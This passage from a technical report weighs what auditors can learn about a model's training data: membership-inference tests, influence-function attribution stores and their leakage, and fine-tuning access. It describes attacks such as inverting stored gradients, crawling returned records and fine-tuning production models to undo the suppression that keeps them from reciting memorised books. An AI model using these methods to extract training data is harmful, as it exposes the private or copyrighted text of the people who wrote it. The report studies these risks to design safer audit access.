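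The table gives AUCs for some of their tests. "Best without gradients" is the highest score among the tests that used the model's output but neither gradients nor fine-tuning.

| Test and model | Data | Loss alone | Best without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS, LLaMA-7B | WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| GDS, LLaMA-7B | BookTection | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| GDS, LLaMA-7B | BookMIA | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
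| GDS, Pythia-6.9B | MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| GDS, Pythia-6.9B | MIMIR, web pages | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| G-Drift, Llama 3.2 1B | WikiMIA as questions | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| G-Drift, Gemma 3 4B | World Facts | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On WikiMIA with LLaMA-7B, GDS found 84% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 14% for the loss. (Zhang and colleagues also report results on a fifth dataset, ArxivTection. The loss-based scores there almost exactly repeat the WikiMIA ones for all five models, which looks like a copying error.)

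A developer could run either test on its own servers and return a score instead of the raw gradient, since GDS reduces a text's gradient to 1,792 numbers on LLaMA-7B and G-Drift needs only seven. So a summary chosen to protect the weights doesn't necessarily protect the training data. For example, the gradient's norm reveals very little about the weights, but Nasr and colleagues found that it was closely tied to how well their membership attack worked.

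### What else the benchmarks measure

In WikiMIA, the members are older Wikipedia articles and the non-members date from 2023, so someone with no access to the model could sort many of them by looking for the year. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by deleting every year from the texts. The AUC of GDS fell from 0.96 to 0.84, and that of Min-K%++, the best of the loss-based tests, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. GDS fell less, but names and events also date an article, so some articles can still be sorted without the model.

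MIMIR is a fairer benchmark because it draws members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same sources in the Pile, a public text collection. On Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, GDS did worse than a loss-based test on Wikipedia and only slightly better than one on web pages. Averaged over seven sources, the gain from GDS was 1.3% on Pythia and just under 3% on two other models trained on the Pile.

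The average gain on LLaMA-7B was 16.6%, which is suspicious because Meta didn't train LLaMA-7B on the Pile. Its training data overlapped with some of MIMIR's sources, but not with DM Mathematics, a set of machine-generated maths problems, yet GDS scored 0.95 on it. A sound membership test should score about 0.5 on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of problems differ in some other way, which the classifier learned from its labelled examples. MIMIR has several versions, some of which keep only non-members that share few phrases with the training text, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which they used.

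GDS also learned from hundreds of labelled texts, while the loss-based tests had none. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with guesses from Min-K%++, the AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.96 to 0.86, and the share of members found at a 5% false positive rate fell from 84% to 40%. When they trained the classifier on ArxivTection and tested it on WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.66. An auditor with a disputed document is closer to this case, because nobody will supply labelled examples of the same kind from the same model.

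G-Drift has a more serious problem with its non-members. Some are questions about events after the model's training, and others pair a real question with a plausible wrong answer. A model can assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one without having been trained on that question, so a test that detects whether answers are true would score well here. The baselines are also puzzling, since a test based on the least likely tokens scored 0.84 while perplexity, computed from the same probabilities, scored 0.50.

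The gradient step also seems to contribute little. Without the features measured after the step, the AUC on WikiMIA fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 on Llama and by about 0.01 on the other two models. The paper is inconsistent about whether members drift more or less than non-members. Its results are best read as evidence about material that a developer deliberately fine-tuned a model on, and they don't show that G-Drift would detect a page from pretraining.

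#### Recent results without labels

The strongest recent tests that don't use labels do much worse on pretraining data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that uses no gradients. It subtracts part of the model's uncertainty about the next token from the loss, so a low loss is stronger evidence of membership when many different tokens could have come next. The test beat seven others, with an average AUC of 0.696 on WikiMIA, and found 22% of members at a 5% false positive rate. On a similar benchmark made from Stack Exchange posts, the figures were 0.628 and 14.4%. Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date, so even these scores may be too high.

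Ranjan and colleagues cite a large 2025 evaluation in which even LiRA had limited success against GPT-2-style models trained on a realistic amount of text. This is discouraging because LiRA's attacker can train reference models, which an auditor could hardly afford to do at the scale of a frontier model.

Gradients may still improve on these figures. With guessed labels, GDS scored 0.81 on OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.657 for Ke and colleagues' test. But if the guesses partly follow the articles' dates, a classifier trained on them will also learn to separate articles by date. The fairest available evidence comes from the MIMIR results on models trained on the Pile, where gradients improved the average by one to three percent.

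### What a result says about one document

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Ke and colleagues' test on WikiMIA has rates of 22% and 5%, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 4.4. If the auditor had good reason to think the odds were even, a positive result raises the probability to 81%. If only one in a hundred such documents was in the training data, it raises the probability to about 4%. Even the best GDS result, which found 99% of members on BookMIA at a 5% false-positive rate, would raise the probability in the second case to only about 17%.

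This calculation assumes that the 5% applies to the document in question. A press release full of standard phrases might pass far more often than the benchmark's non-members did. The auditor can't tell whether it does without testing similar documents that the developer certainly didn't use.

It can also be unclear what counts as the same document, because an unseen text may overlap heavily with training text, as Ke and colleagues point out. For example, a model may have been trained on other sites that quoted a news article, so a positive result for the article wouldn't show that the developer copied it from the newspaper.

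A developer could also contest the finding by producing a model without the disputed record that membership tests can't distinguish from the original. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reports that this worked for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, and even more often against attacks designed for low false-positive rates. Those datasets are small, and doing the same for a large language model would be far more expensive, but the result is a reason not to treat a membership score as proof.

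A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a test that finds 22% of members misses the other 78%. Unusual documents are probably the best ones to test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* that the examples hardest for an image classifier to learn are also the most exposed to membership inference.

An auditor could reasonably use a score to decide which documents to ask the developer about, but none of these methods would justify a public statement that a frontier model was trained on a particular article.

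### What results say about a whole collection

Even a test that is weak on a single document can provide strong evidence when applied to many. If a newspaper runs Ke and colleagues' test on 1,000 articles at a 5% false-positive rate, the test should flag about 50, give or take 7, if the developer used none of them, and about 220 if the developer used all of them. Chance alone would almost never produce that difference.

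Averaging over more articles removes chance errors but not bias, so it can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the newspaper's house style causes the test to flag 8% of articles that the developer never used. The test will then flag about 80 of 1,000 such articles. That is more than four standard deviations above the expected 50, and it would wrongly suggest that the developer had used about 18% of the archive.

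The comparison therefore needs documents from the same source and period that the developer can't have seen, such as articles that the newspaper wrote but never published. Randomly choosing which records to plant in the training data is better still, because the planted and held-out records then differ in topic and style only by chance. The developer must do this before training, so an auditor who arrives later has to use the closest match available.

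Neither of the 2026 gradient papers tests whole collections. Ranjan and colleagues leave that to future work. Zhang and colleagues mention an existing method that compares a model's embeddings before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of a dataset the model has seen, but this method can't identify individual documents.

Searching the training corpus is a better test than any of these, if the developer allows it and the corpus is complete. Membership inference is more useful when the developer refuses a search, or when the auditor wants an independent check on what the developer says the corpus contained.

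## Deciding what training-data attribution queries may return

In a training-data attribution query, the auditor supplies something the model wrote, such as a paragraph recommending a dangerous drug dose, and the system ranks the developer's training examples by how much each contributed to it. Membership inference only tests a text the auditor already has, but an attribution query can return documents the auditor has never seen. The developer therefore has to decide whether the answer may include the documents, something less specific, or only a number.

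### How an influence function ranks examples

The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss on the output changes. That takes one training run per example, which nobody can afford for a large model. An influence function estimates the result from gradients:

influence of example z on output q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(q) is the query gradient, the parameter gradient of the loss on the auditor's chosen output.
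- ∇L(z) is the parameter gradient of the loss on the training example.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse curvature, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. If the curvature along some weight is high, the rest of the data holds that weight firmly in place and removing one example hardly moves it. The inverse therefore shrinks the contribution of high-curvature weights and enlarges that of low-curvature ones.

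A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the output, so the example made the output more likely.

If a model has two weights, with curvature 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the inverse curvature multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. A query gradient of (2, 1) then becomes (0.5, 2), and each training example's score is the dot product of (0.5, 2) with that example's gradient.

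| Training example | Gradient | Score ignoring curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2.5 |

B comes first, although A would if we ignored the curvature. C worked against the output.

This calculation uses the developer's data directly. In the earlier example, two developers trained identical models, one on targets 2 and 4 and the other on targets 3 and 3. For the input 2 with the target 5, the query gradient is 2 and the curvature is 1, so the first developer's examples score 2 and −2, while the second's both score 0. One attribution query therefore distinguishes the two training sets, which no number of ordinary gradient queries could do.

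### Storing a gradient for every document

A large model's Hessian is too big to compute, so attribution systems either approximate it or leave it out. K-FAC, a common approximation, estimates each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the backpropagated errors.

The training gradients are also a problem because they are large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the size of one example's gradient at 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. But a training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the developer can compute it once, compress it and reuse it for every later query. In *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), answering 487 queries about a small GPT-2 model took 20 hours with recomputed training gradients and between a few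 seconds and five minutes with stored ones.

*LoRIF* shrinks each layer's gradient by multiplying it on both sides by random matrices, then stores a low-rank approximation of the result. This is often just two lists of numbers whose outer product is close to the shrunken gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training documents, uses this format to store 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues built a store for Apertus-70B that covers 3.8 million fine-tuning examples in about 1.3 terabytes. Running 1,000 queries against it took 14 minutes. Uncompressed 16-bit gradients would have needed more than 500,000 terabytes.

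Heo and colleagues' system goes further by using the curvature and the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, then recording only each coordinate's sign and one scale per weight matrix. For a 32-billion-weight model, this reduces the storage per example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. On GPT-2, where they could check the scores by retraining, 96 KB per example gave better predictions than rival compression methods did with 1,536 KB. On the larger models, they could only check agreement with an uncompressed influence estimate, which may itself be wrong.

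Both systems index fine-tuning data, and Li and colleagues leave pretraining scale to future work. Computing time and storage alone wouldn't rule out indexing pretraining data. Heo and colleagues measured 0.247 seconds per example on one processor for the 32-billion-weight model. At that rate, 1,000 processors could index 10 billion documents of similar length in about a month, and the store would take up 1.2 petabytes.

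### Whether a leaked store could be inverted

Uncompressed per-example gradients are, as noted earlier, the easiest kind to invert, and *SPEAR* (2024) does it exactly for ReLU networks.

Compressing gradients makes it harder to recover training data from them. *GraSS* (2025) notes that random projection can destroy the exact correspondence between a gradient's entries and the model's weights. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) argues that low-rank compression may discard information that gradient inversion needs. Both remarks concern gradients sent between machines during training, and there seems to be no published attack on an attribution store.

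The token test from federated learning would probably fail on a rank-one store, because each record keeps only one direction per layer, which blends all the document's tokens. Higher ranks are riskier. The most accurate GPT-2 store in *LoRIF* has rank 32 and reduces each layer's inputs to a quarter of their width, or 192 numbers for most layers. For a document shorter than 32 tokens, this store could keep the whole span of the projected inputs, so the test might still work.

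The small size of the records isn't a reliable safeguard either. A 1,000-token document is about 4 KB of text, so a 116 KB record is nearly 30 times as large as the document it describes. An attacker with the weights and the projection could guess a text, compress its gradient the same way, and adjust the guess until its record matched the original.

Checking a text the attacker already suspects would be easier. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of vision models, found that random projection to 8,192 numbers was enough to preserve the distances among 20,000 gradients to within about 10%. A stored document's record should therefore be nearly the same as that of an exact copy, but not that of an unrelated text. In the one-bit format, the 32-billion-weight model's record holds about 900,000 signs. If the signs behaved like coin flips, an unrelated text would match about half of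 them, so a match on nearly all would be close to proof of membership and much stronger evidence than any test in the previous section provides.

All of these attacks need the weights and the projection matrices. A thief with only the store could do little more than compare its entries to find duplicates. The developer should keep the projection matrices separately from the store, and guard a compressed store as closely as full-size gradients.

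### What returned records revealed in small models

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) provides the best evidence on returning training examples. The researchers trained logistic regression models, a simple type of linear classifier, on three datasets: census records (Adult), patient records (Hospital) and photographs of dogs and fish. A pretrained network first converted each photograph into 2,048 numbers. The models were small enough that the researchers could compute exact influence scores by retraining once for each record, with that record left out.

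They then queried each model with each of its training records and returned the one, five or ten records with the largest influence, positive or negative. If the queried record was among those returned, the query had revealed that it was in the training data.

| Dataset | Training records | 1 released | 5 released | 10 released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% |
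| Dog/Fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% |

With five records released, the queries exposed nearly two thirds of the Hospital data and roughly a quarter of each of the other two datasets. Unlike statistical membership tests, this test has no false positives, because the system returns only training records. However, a record that the system does not return may still be in the training data.

Unusual records were often more exposed. When five records were released, 84% of the bird photographs were exposed, as was every patient under ten, though there were only a few of each. But Black people in the Adult data were somewhat less exposed than average, and people under 20 were hardly exposed at all. Larger training sets lowered the share of records exposed but raised the number.

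#### Following answers from record to record

An attacker who has no records to test can submit any input, receive five training records, submit each of those, and continue until nothing new appears. Shokri and colleagues drew this as a graph, with an arrow from each record to the five that its query returns, and looked for groups in which every record eventually leads to every other. The largest group averaged 228 records in Hospital, 167 in Adult and 50 in Dog/Fish. Starting from a random record usually recovered slightly more than the largest group, which in Hospital was about a tenth of the patient data. The attack could not reach most of the Adult records because no training record's query returned them.

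Another of their attacks avoids finding the same influential records repeatedly. After finding a record, the attacker works out which inputs give that record zero influence and searches only among those. In the two-weight example, where B came first, a query gradient of (8, −0.5) becomes (2, −1) after the curvature adjustment. This gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 6, so A comes first. Each discovery uses up about one dimension of the input, so the number of features limits how many records the attack can find. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 Dog/Fish records, which had 2,048 features, but only 4% to 5% of the records in the other datasets, which had 104 and 127 features.

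This attack relies on numerical scores and freely chosen inputs. It would be much harder against a service that accepts only text and returns rankings without scores.

### Self-influence as a membership test

The same formula can score a text against itself. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) found that images in the training set had self-influence close to zero, while many images outside it had very large values. Training examples tend to have small gradients, and the self-influence formula uses the gradient twice. The paper's test labels an image as a member if its score falls within a narrow range and the model classifies it correctly.

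This is consistent with Shokri and colleagues' finding that training records often ranked first in their own lists. Those lists ranked records only against other members, whereas Cohen and Giryes compared members with non-members.

They report that the test beat earlier attacks on most of their models, each trained on 100 to 25,000 images. The table gives the accuracy for the largest training set, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

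| Dataset | Self-influence | Attack using only the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.4% | 97.8% |

At that size, self-influence performed worse than the simpler attack on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it flagged every member but also 45% of non-members, so a positive result only slightly more than doubles the odds of membership. Cohen and Giryes also set their thresholds using known members, which an auditor would rarely have. Suri and colleagues found self-influence no better than the loss.

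Oksuz and colleagues class this attack as needing privileged access, because model owners normally compute such quantities during training or debugging. A developer who lets auditors request the influence of any text on any other would also give them self-influence scores if they could enter the same text twice. The scores could also show which records are easiest to attack. *WaKA* (2024) found a close link between self-attribution and successful membership attacks, though only in nearest-neighbour models.

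### From 2,000 records to a web-scale corpus

Shokri and colleagues' percentages don't transfer to a language model. Their experiments used exact scores, a linear classifier and a dataset so small that removing one record could noticeably change the model. When a language model is trained on billions of documents, each document has a tiny effect on the model, and the scores are approximate.

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested how accurately influence functions trace a model's behavior to its training data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They selected test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern,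 up to 86% of the top ten results were removed sentences. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one corpus and 26% on the other.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may have influenced the model, since it can learn from indirect evidence, but they aren't what an auditor would call the source. The scores also depend on chance during training, and these experiments used one run per setting.

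Larger models still have this problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, the top result for Apertus-70B averaged 2.9 out of 5 for relevance, as rated by a language model. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) used influence functions to trace leaked personal information to its source documents, and found that the scores could overrate documents containing tokens with large gradients.

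This noise probably doesn't protect the data against queries that copy it exactly. Many systems, including the ones that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, divide each gradient by its length so that long gradients don't dominate. An example's score against itself is then 1, the highest possible, however crude the curvature estimate. An auditor who submits a suspected document word for word could therefore see it come back first, even from a huge corpus. In practice the developer may have cut the document into pieces or joined it to others before training, which would weaken the match. Nobody seems to have measured how often such queries succeed on a language model, but the risk is still a good reason to accept only outputs that the model produced in answer to a prompt, and to refuse pasted documents.

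Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If 200 websites carried the same news story, the copies would have nearly the same gradient and could fill the top of the ranking. The auditor would learn that the story was in the corpus but not which site mattered. Removing any one copy would change almost nothing, because 199 would remain, even if the story as a whole had shaped the model's answer. The system should group the copies before ranking and return them as one entry with a count.

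Using each returned record as the next query also becomes less productive when the corpus is large. An auditor who makes 10,000 queries and receives ten documents each time sees at most 100,000 documents, or 0.001% of a 10-billion-document corpus. But if the auditor steered the queries towards refusals, the same number of answers could cover all the examples in a 50,000-example safety training set. Developers most want to protect small fine-tuning sets like this, which also most resemble Shokri and colleagues' data.

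### Comparing the possible answers

The table compares six things that a system could return to the auditor investigating the dangerous drug dose.

| Answer | What it leaks | What the auditor can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The documents, including other people's private data, and proof that they were in the corpus | Which documents encouraged the advice, and whether they are really relevant |
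| Excerpt | Part of each document, possibly more with each query | The same, if the excerpt contains the relevant passage |
| Random identifier | Which outputs share sources | Whether several bad answers trace back to the same documents |
| Source category | The mix of training data, and membership where a category is small | Whether the advice came from web pages, licensed books or fine-tuning |
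| Score for a text the auditor supplies | Statistical evidence of membership | Whether training on that text would encourage the advice |
| Aggregate | Little for large groups, much for small or overlapping ones | Whether a few documents or thousands account for the influence |

An auditor can check the ranking only if the query returns full text, and Sindlinger and colleagues' results show how much the ranking needs checking. An auditor who sees only that nine of the top ten documents came from a medical forum can't tell whether they discuss the drug or merely mention its name. The people who wrote those documents also have an interest in what the query returns, though they usually took no part in negotiating the access. Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming separately who makes a query, whose data the answer concerns and who might attack.

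If the system returns the excerpt that best matches each query, an auditor can vary the query and assemble the document piece by piece. Always returning the same excerpt from a given document prevents this, but that excerpt will sometimes be irrelevant to the query.

Identifiers need to be random. A web address reveals which page the developer used, and a fingerprint computed from the text lets anyone with a candidate document check it for an exact match. If the random identifiers stay the same throughout the audit, the auditor can still see whether 50 harmful answers share a source and request particular documents later. The system should leave out the scores, since a score of 1 could confirm that the query was itself a training document.

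Source categories help identify the training stage or dataset to examine, which is probably the most important information for fixing a model. They also reveal something about how the developer assembled its data, though a category such as "web pages" reveals very little. A category containing a single publisher would show that the developer used that publisher's work.

Returning scores for texts the auditor supplies is safer than it sounds if the system computes each score afresh. The formula works for any text, whether or not the developer trained on it, and the training data then affects the score only through the weights and the curvature. The auditor can learn whether a suspicious leaflet would push the model towards the dangerous dose, but not directly whether the leaflet was in the corpus. If the system instead looks the text up in the gradient store and reports an error when it isn't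 there, the auditor has a perfect membership test.

#### Averages and totals

Aggregates hide individual documents only if the groups are large and the auditor can't choose them freely. An auditor who requests the total influence of a newspaper's articles up to 3 May, and then up to 4 May, can subtract the first total from the second to get the influence of the articles from 4 May alone.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested a related risk in *Curation Leaks*. Developers sometimes use a private dataset to choose useful examples from a public one, scoring each public example by its average gradient-based influence over the private records. An attacker who sees the scores and has a list of candidate private records can compute what each candidate would contribute to them. Because each score averages the contributions of the private records, the attacker can then solve for the set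 of candidates that best fits the scores.

On large private datasets this did little better than guessing. But in a test with 1,000 private images, an attack found every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. Wahdany and colleagues then added noise under differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the distribution of possible answers. With a weak guarantee (ε = 100), the attack found 33.2% of members, and with a stronger one (ε = 10) it found 1.7%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

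The private records in that study corresponded to the auditor's query, whereas in an audit they are the training examples. The sums work the same way, but the attack would be much harder for an auditor without the weights, who can't compute each candidate's contribution. A developer can reasonably return totals for fixed, non-overlapping groups of at least several thousand documents, and should add noise if it has to report on smaller groups.

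#### Starting with the least revealing answer

The auditor rarely needs full text for every query. They could begin with totals by training stage. If fine-tuning accounts for most of the influence on the dangerous advice, they could ask for the rankings within that stage, with random identifiers in place of the documents, and see which identifiers recur across many bad answers. They would then ask to read some documents, perhaps 20 of those that recur and 20 drawn at random from the rest of the rankings. Because the developer runs the system, the auditor would have to trust its categories and totals without the random sample.

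## Judging what fine-tuning access exposes

What an auditor can learn from fine-tuning access depends on what they get back:

- **Replies only.** The fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends it prompts.
- **Replies and training losses.** The service also reports the loss at each training step.
- **Changed weights.** The auditor also receives the result of the training, either as a separate adapter or as a full set of weights with the adapter merged in.

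Changed weights can give back the gradients that produced them. But the best-documented leak, of memorised training text, needs only replies.

### Working back from changed weights to gradients

As with successive checkpoints, a single step of plain gradient descent reveals the gradient to anyone who knows the learning rate:

gradient = (old weights − new weights) / learning rate

The toy layer from earlier had weights with rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1) and a gradient with rows (2, 1, 3) and (−4, −2, −6). One step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (0.8, 1.9, −0.3) and (0.4, 1.2, −0.4). Subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by 0.1 gives the gradient exactly.

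This is useful when the developer returns only the difference in weights or an adapter. An auditor with both full sets of weights doesn't need it, because they already have the model. Suppose the toy layer has a rank-one adapter with A = (1, 0, 0) and B starting at zero. The first step leaves A alone and changes B to (−0.2, 0.4), which is a multiple of the error, (1, −2). A second step on the same example changes A to (1.12, 0.06, 0.18) by adding 0.06 times the layer's input activation, (2, 1, 3). So an auditor who knows A's starting values can recover the directions of both the error and the activation from a two-step adapter.

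Longer training makes individual gradients harder to recover from the total weight change because each step starts from weights that previous steps have changed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyzes this effect in a small linear network. The extra term that these shifting weights add shrinks with the square of the error, and errors are usually small in fine-tuning. The total change is then close to a sum of ordinary gradients, and any one of them is hard to recover mostly because of how many different examples contribute to the sum.

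Updates from adaptive optimisers reveal less about the gradient. Adam divides its running average of the gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. In the toy layer, the three weights in the top row would each fall by 0.1 and the three in the bottom row would each rise by 0.1. The auditor would learn the signs of the gradient's entries but not their sizes.

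These protections depend on settings that some services let the user choose. If the auditor can choose plain gradient descent, a batch size of one and a single step, and can download the adapter, they effectively have gradient access.

### Reading gradients from training losses

The first loss that a fine-tuning service reports is the original model's loss on the auditor's text, because no weights have changed yet. Most membership tests start from that number. A developer who hides token probabilities to prevent such tests shouldn't report exact training losses for single texts.

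Losses reported after a fine-tuning step reveal information about gradients. A small gradient step on a text lowers its loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of its gradient. In the toy example, the loss is 2.5 and the squared length is 70. One step at a learning rate of 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.0695, which suggests a squared length of 69.5. If the service also reports the loss on a second text, the drop in that loss divided by the learning rate approximates the dot product of the two texts' gradients, which is the attribution score without the curvature correction. An auditor who sees token probabilities can calculate these losses and estimates from the model's replies.

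Each loss gives only one equation, so recovering weights this way would be very slow. Rounding the losses to two decimal places would hide most of the small changes, though not the starting loss.

### Recovering memorised text from replies

In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr, Rando and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train ChatGPT models to continue a text instead of holding a conversation (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025). They then gave each model 1,000 short fragments of text. A reply counted as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, found verbatim in a 9-terabyte collection of public text but not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of replies that counted as memorised.

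| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on text already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues also tried to recover particular documents. They gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 parts of snippets from published books, and it reproduced at least the next 50 tokens for about 4% of the snippets. The rate for books in the training data may be higher, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which snippets the model had seen.

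The researchers could confirm a match only if they had a copy of the text, so their figures cover public documents. An auditor might also receive passages from private or licensed documents, but couldn't easily tell a real passage from an invented one without a copy.

#### The study of copyrighted books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in March, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, that fine-tuned models could reproduce much larger parts of books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write out a passage when given a summary of its plot, then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data. They tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works, and for the other 51 it came from Haruki Murakami's novels.

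They collected 100 replies per passage. Their main measure is the percentage of a book's words in a run of five or more consecutive words that also appears in at least one reply. They discarded overlaps of five or more words with the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 across the 81 books, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, several books scored above 40 and a few reached 85 to 90. Across the three models, the average was 35.24 when the fine-tuning data came from the same author and 48.54 when it came from Murakami. The longest passage in a single reply exceeded 460 words.

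Two further runs tested whether the fine-tuning data had to be under copyright. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels produced about the same scores as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories produced much lower scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on text it probably saw in pretraining restores its access to other pretraining text.

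#### The critique of the measure

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that these headline percentages are invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT study, published the critique in September after prospective plaintiffs asked whether they could cite the book study in court. The main objections are:

- Five words are too few. Researchers normally require about 37, because a fluent writer will often produce shorter matches by chance.
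- The summaries are about half as long as the passages and keep the events in order. A model could rebuild a short phrase from the names and events in the prompt, and removing five-word overlaps wouldn't catch it.
- The study didn't repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes without any memorisation.
- Fine-tuning on machine-written stories still gave GPT-4o a score of 19.4, up from 6.3. That score can't be close to zero in a control and a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

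A version of the study that breaks the results down by match length supports the objection about short matches. When the fine-tuning data was Murakami, 76.6% of the matched words came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from matches of 50 or more. If that 5.6% share is applied to the average score of 48.54, the matches of 50 or more words cover less than 3% of a book.

The same version adds a check for chance matches. Replies about one book scored 11.1 on average against an unrelated book, which is higher than GPT-4o's 7.36 before fine-tuning. This check doesn't settle the objection about summaries, because a summary of one book supplies none of another book's names or events. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its passage and the longest match it produced. That is reassuring about long matches but is weak evidence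 about short ones.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are real and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. Those passages come mostly from very popular books. Matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can release long stretches of some famous books, but the averages of 35 and 49 don't show how much of a typical book a model has memorised.

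Cost also limits what an auditor could do this way. Cooper estimates that the experiments took about 2 million replies per model and cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. Each book took roughly 25,000 replies, so a cap on queries would stop an auditor from repeating the study at this scale. A cap would hinder the ChatGPT method less, since that method found memorised text in nearly a quarter of 1,000 replies.

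### Why fine-tuning sometimes reduces recall

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, found the opposite effect. They gave StarCoder2-15B, an open model for writing code, the first 250 tokens of code samples that had appeared several times in its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 54.9% of the samples. After they fine-tuned it on 20,000 new Java files, it did so for only 23.5%.

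In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B: the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the version trained to follow instructions. They gave each model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the book's text. Fine-tuning barely changed the base model's scores. The instruction-following version reproduced almost nothing before fine-tuning, but afterwards its scores rose for five of nine books. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, it scored about 0.9 out of 1, close to the base model's score.

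The likely explanation is that instruction and safety training keep a model from reciting memorised text but do not erase it. Fine-tuning can undo that suppression. StarCoder2 and the base Llama had no such suppression, so fine-tuning could only leave their recall unchanged or damage it. The damage was probably greater for StarCoder2 because its fine-tuning was much longer and used new material, while Llama's used at most 1,000 samples from old books.

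Liu and colleagues found the same pattern within one family of models. On their measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored as high as 92, and its longest match was 2,680 words. The instruction-following version scored between 10.5 and 24.5, and fine-tuning raised that to between 49.7 and 80.3. Similarly, in the ChatGPT study, the LLaMA 2 model without safety training produced memorised text in 9.64% of replies, more than the chat version did after any fine-tuning.

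Ma and colleagues also make a comparison close to the one Cooper wanted, though with a different measure. Books that Project Gutenberg added after Llama's training cutoff, which the model probably hadn't seen, still scored low after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning simply made models better at guessing how a book continues, those scores should have risen too.

A developer who refuses fine-tuning to protect training text, but lets the auditor query the base model instead, may expose more of that text. A base model may recite more of its training data than a fine-tuned chat model does, yet Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy classes access to a version without harmlessness training as black-box.

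#### Personal details that seemed forgotten

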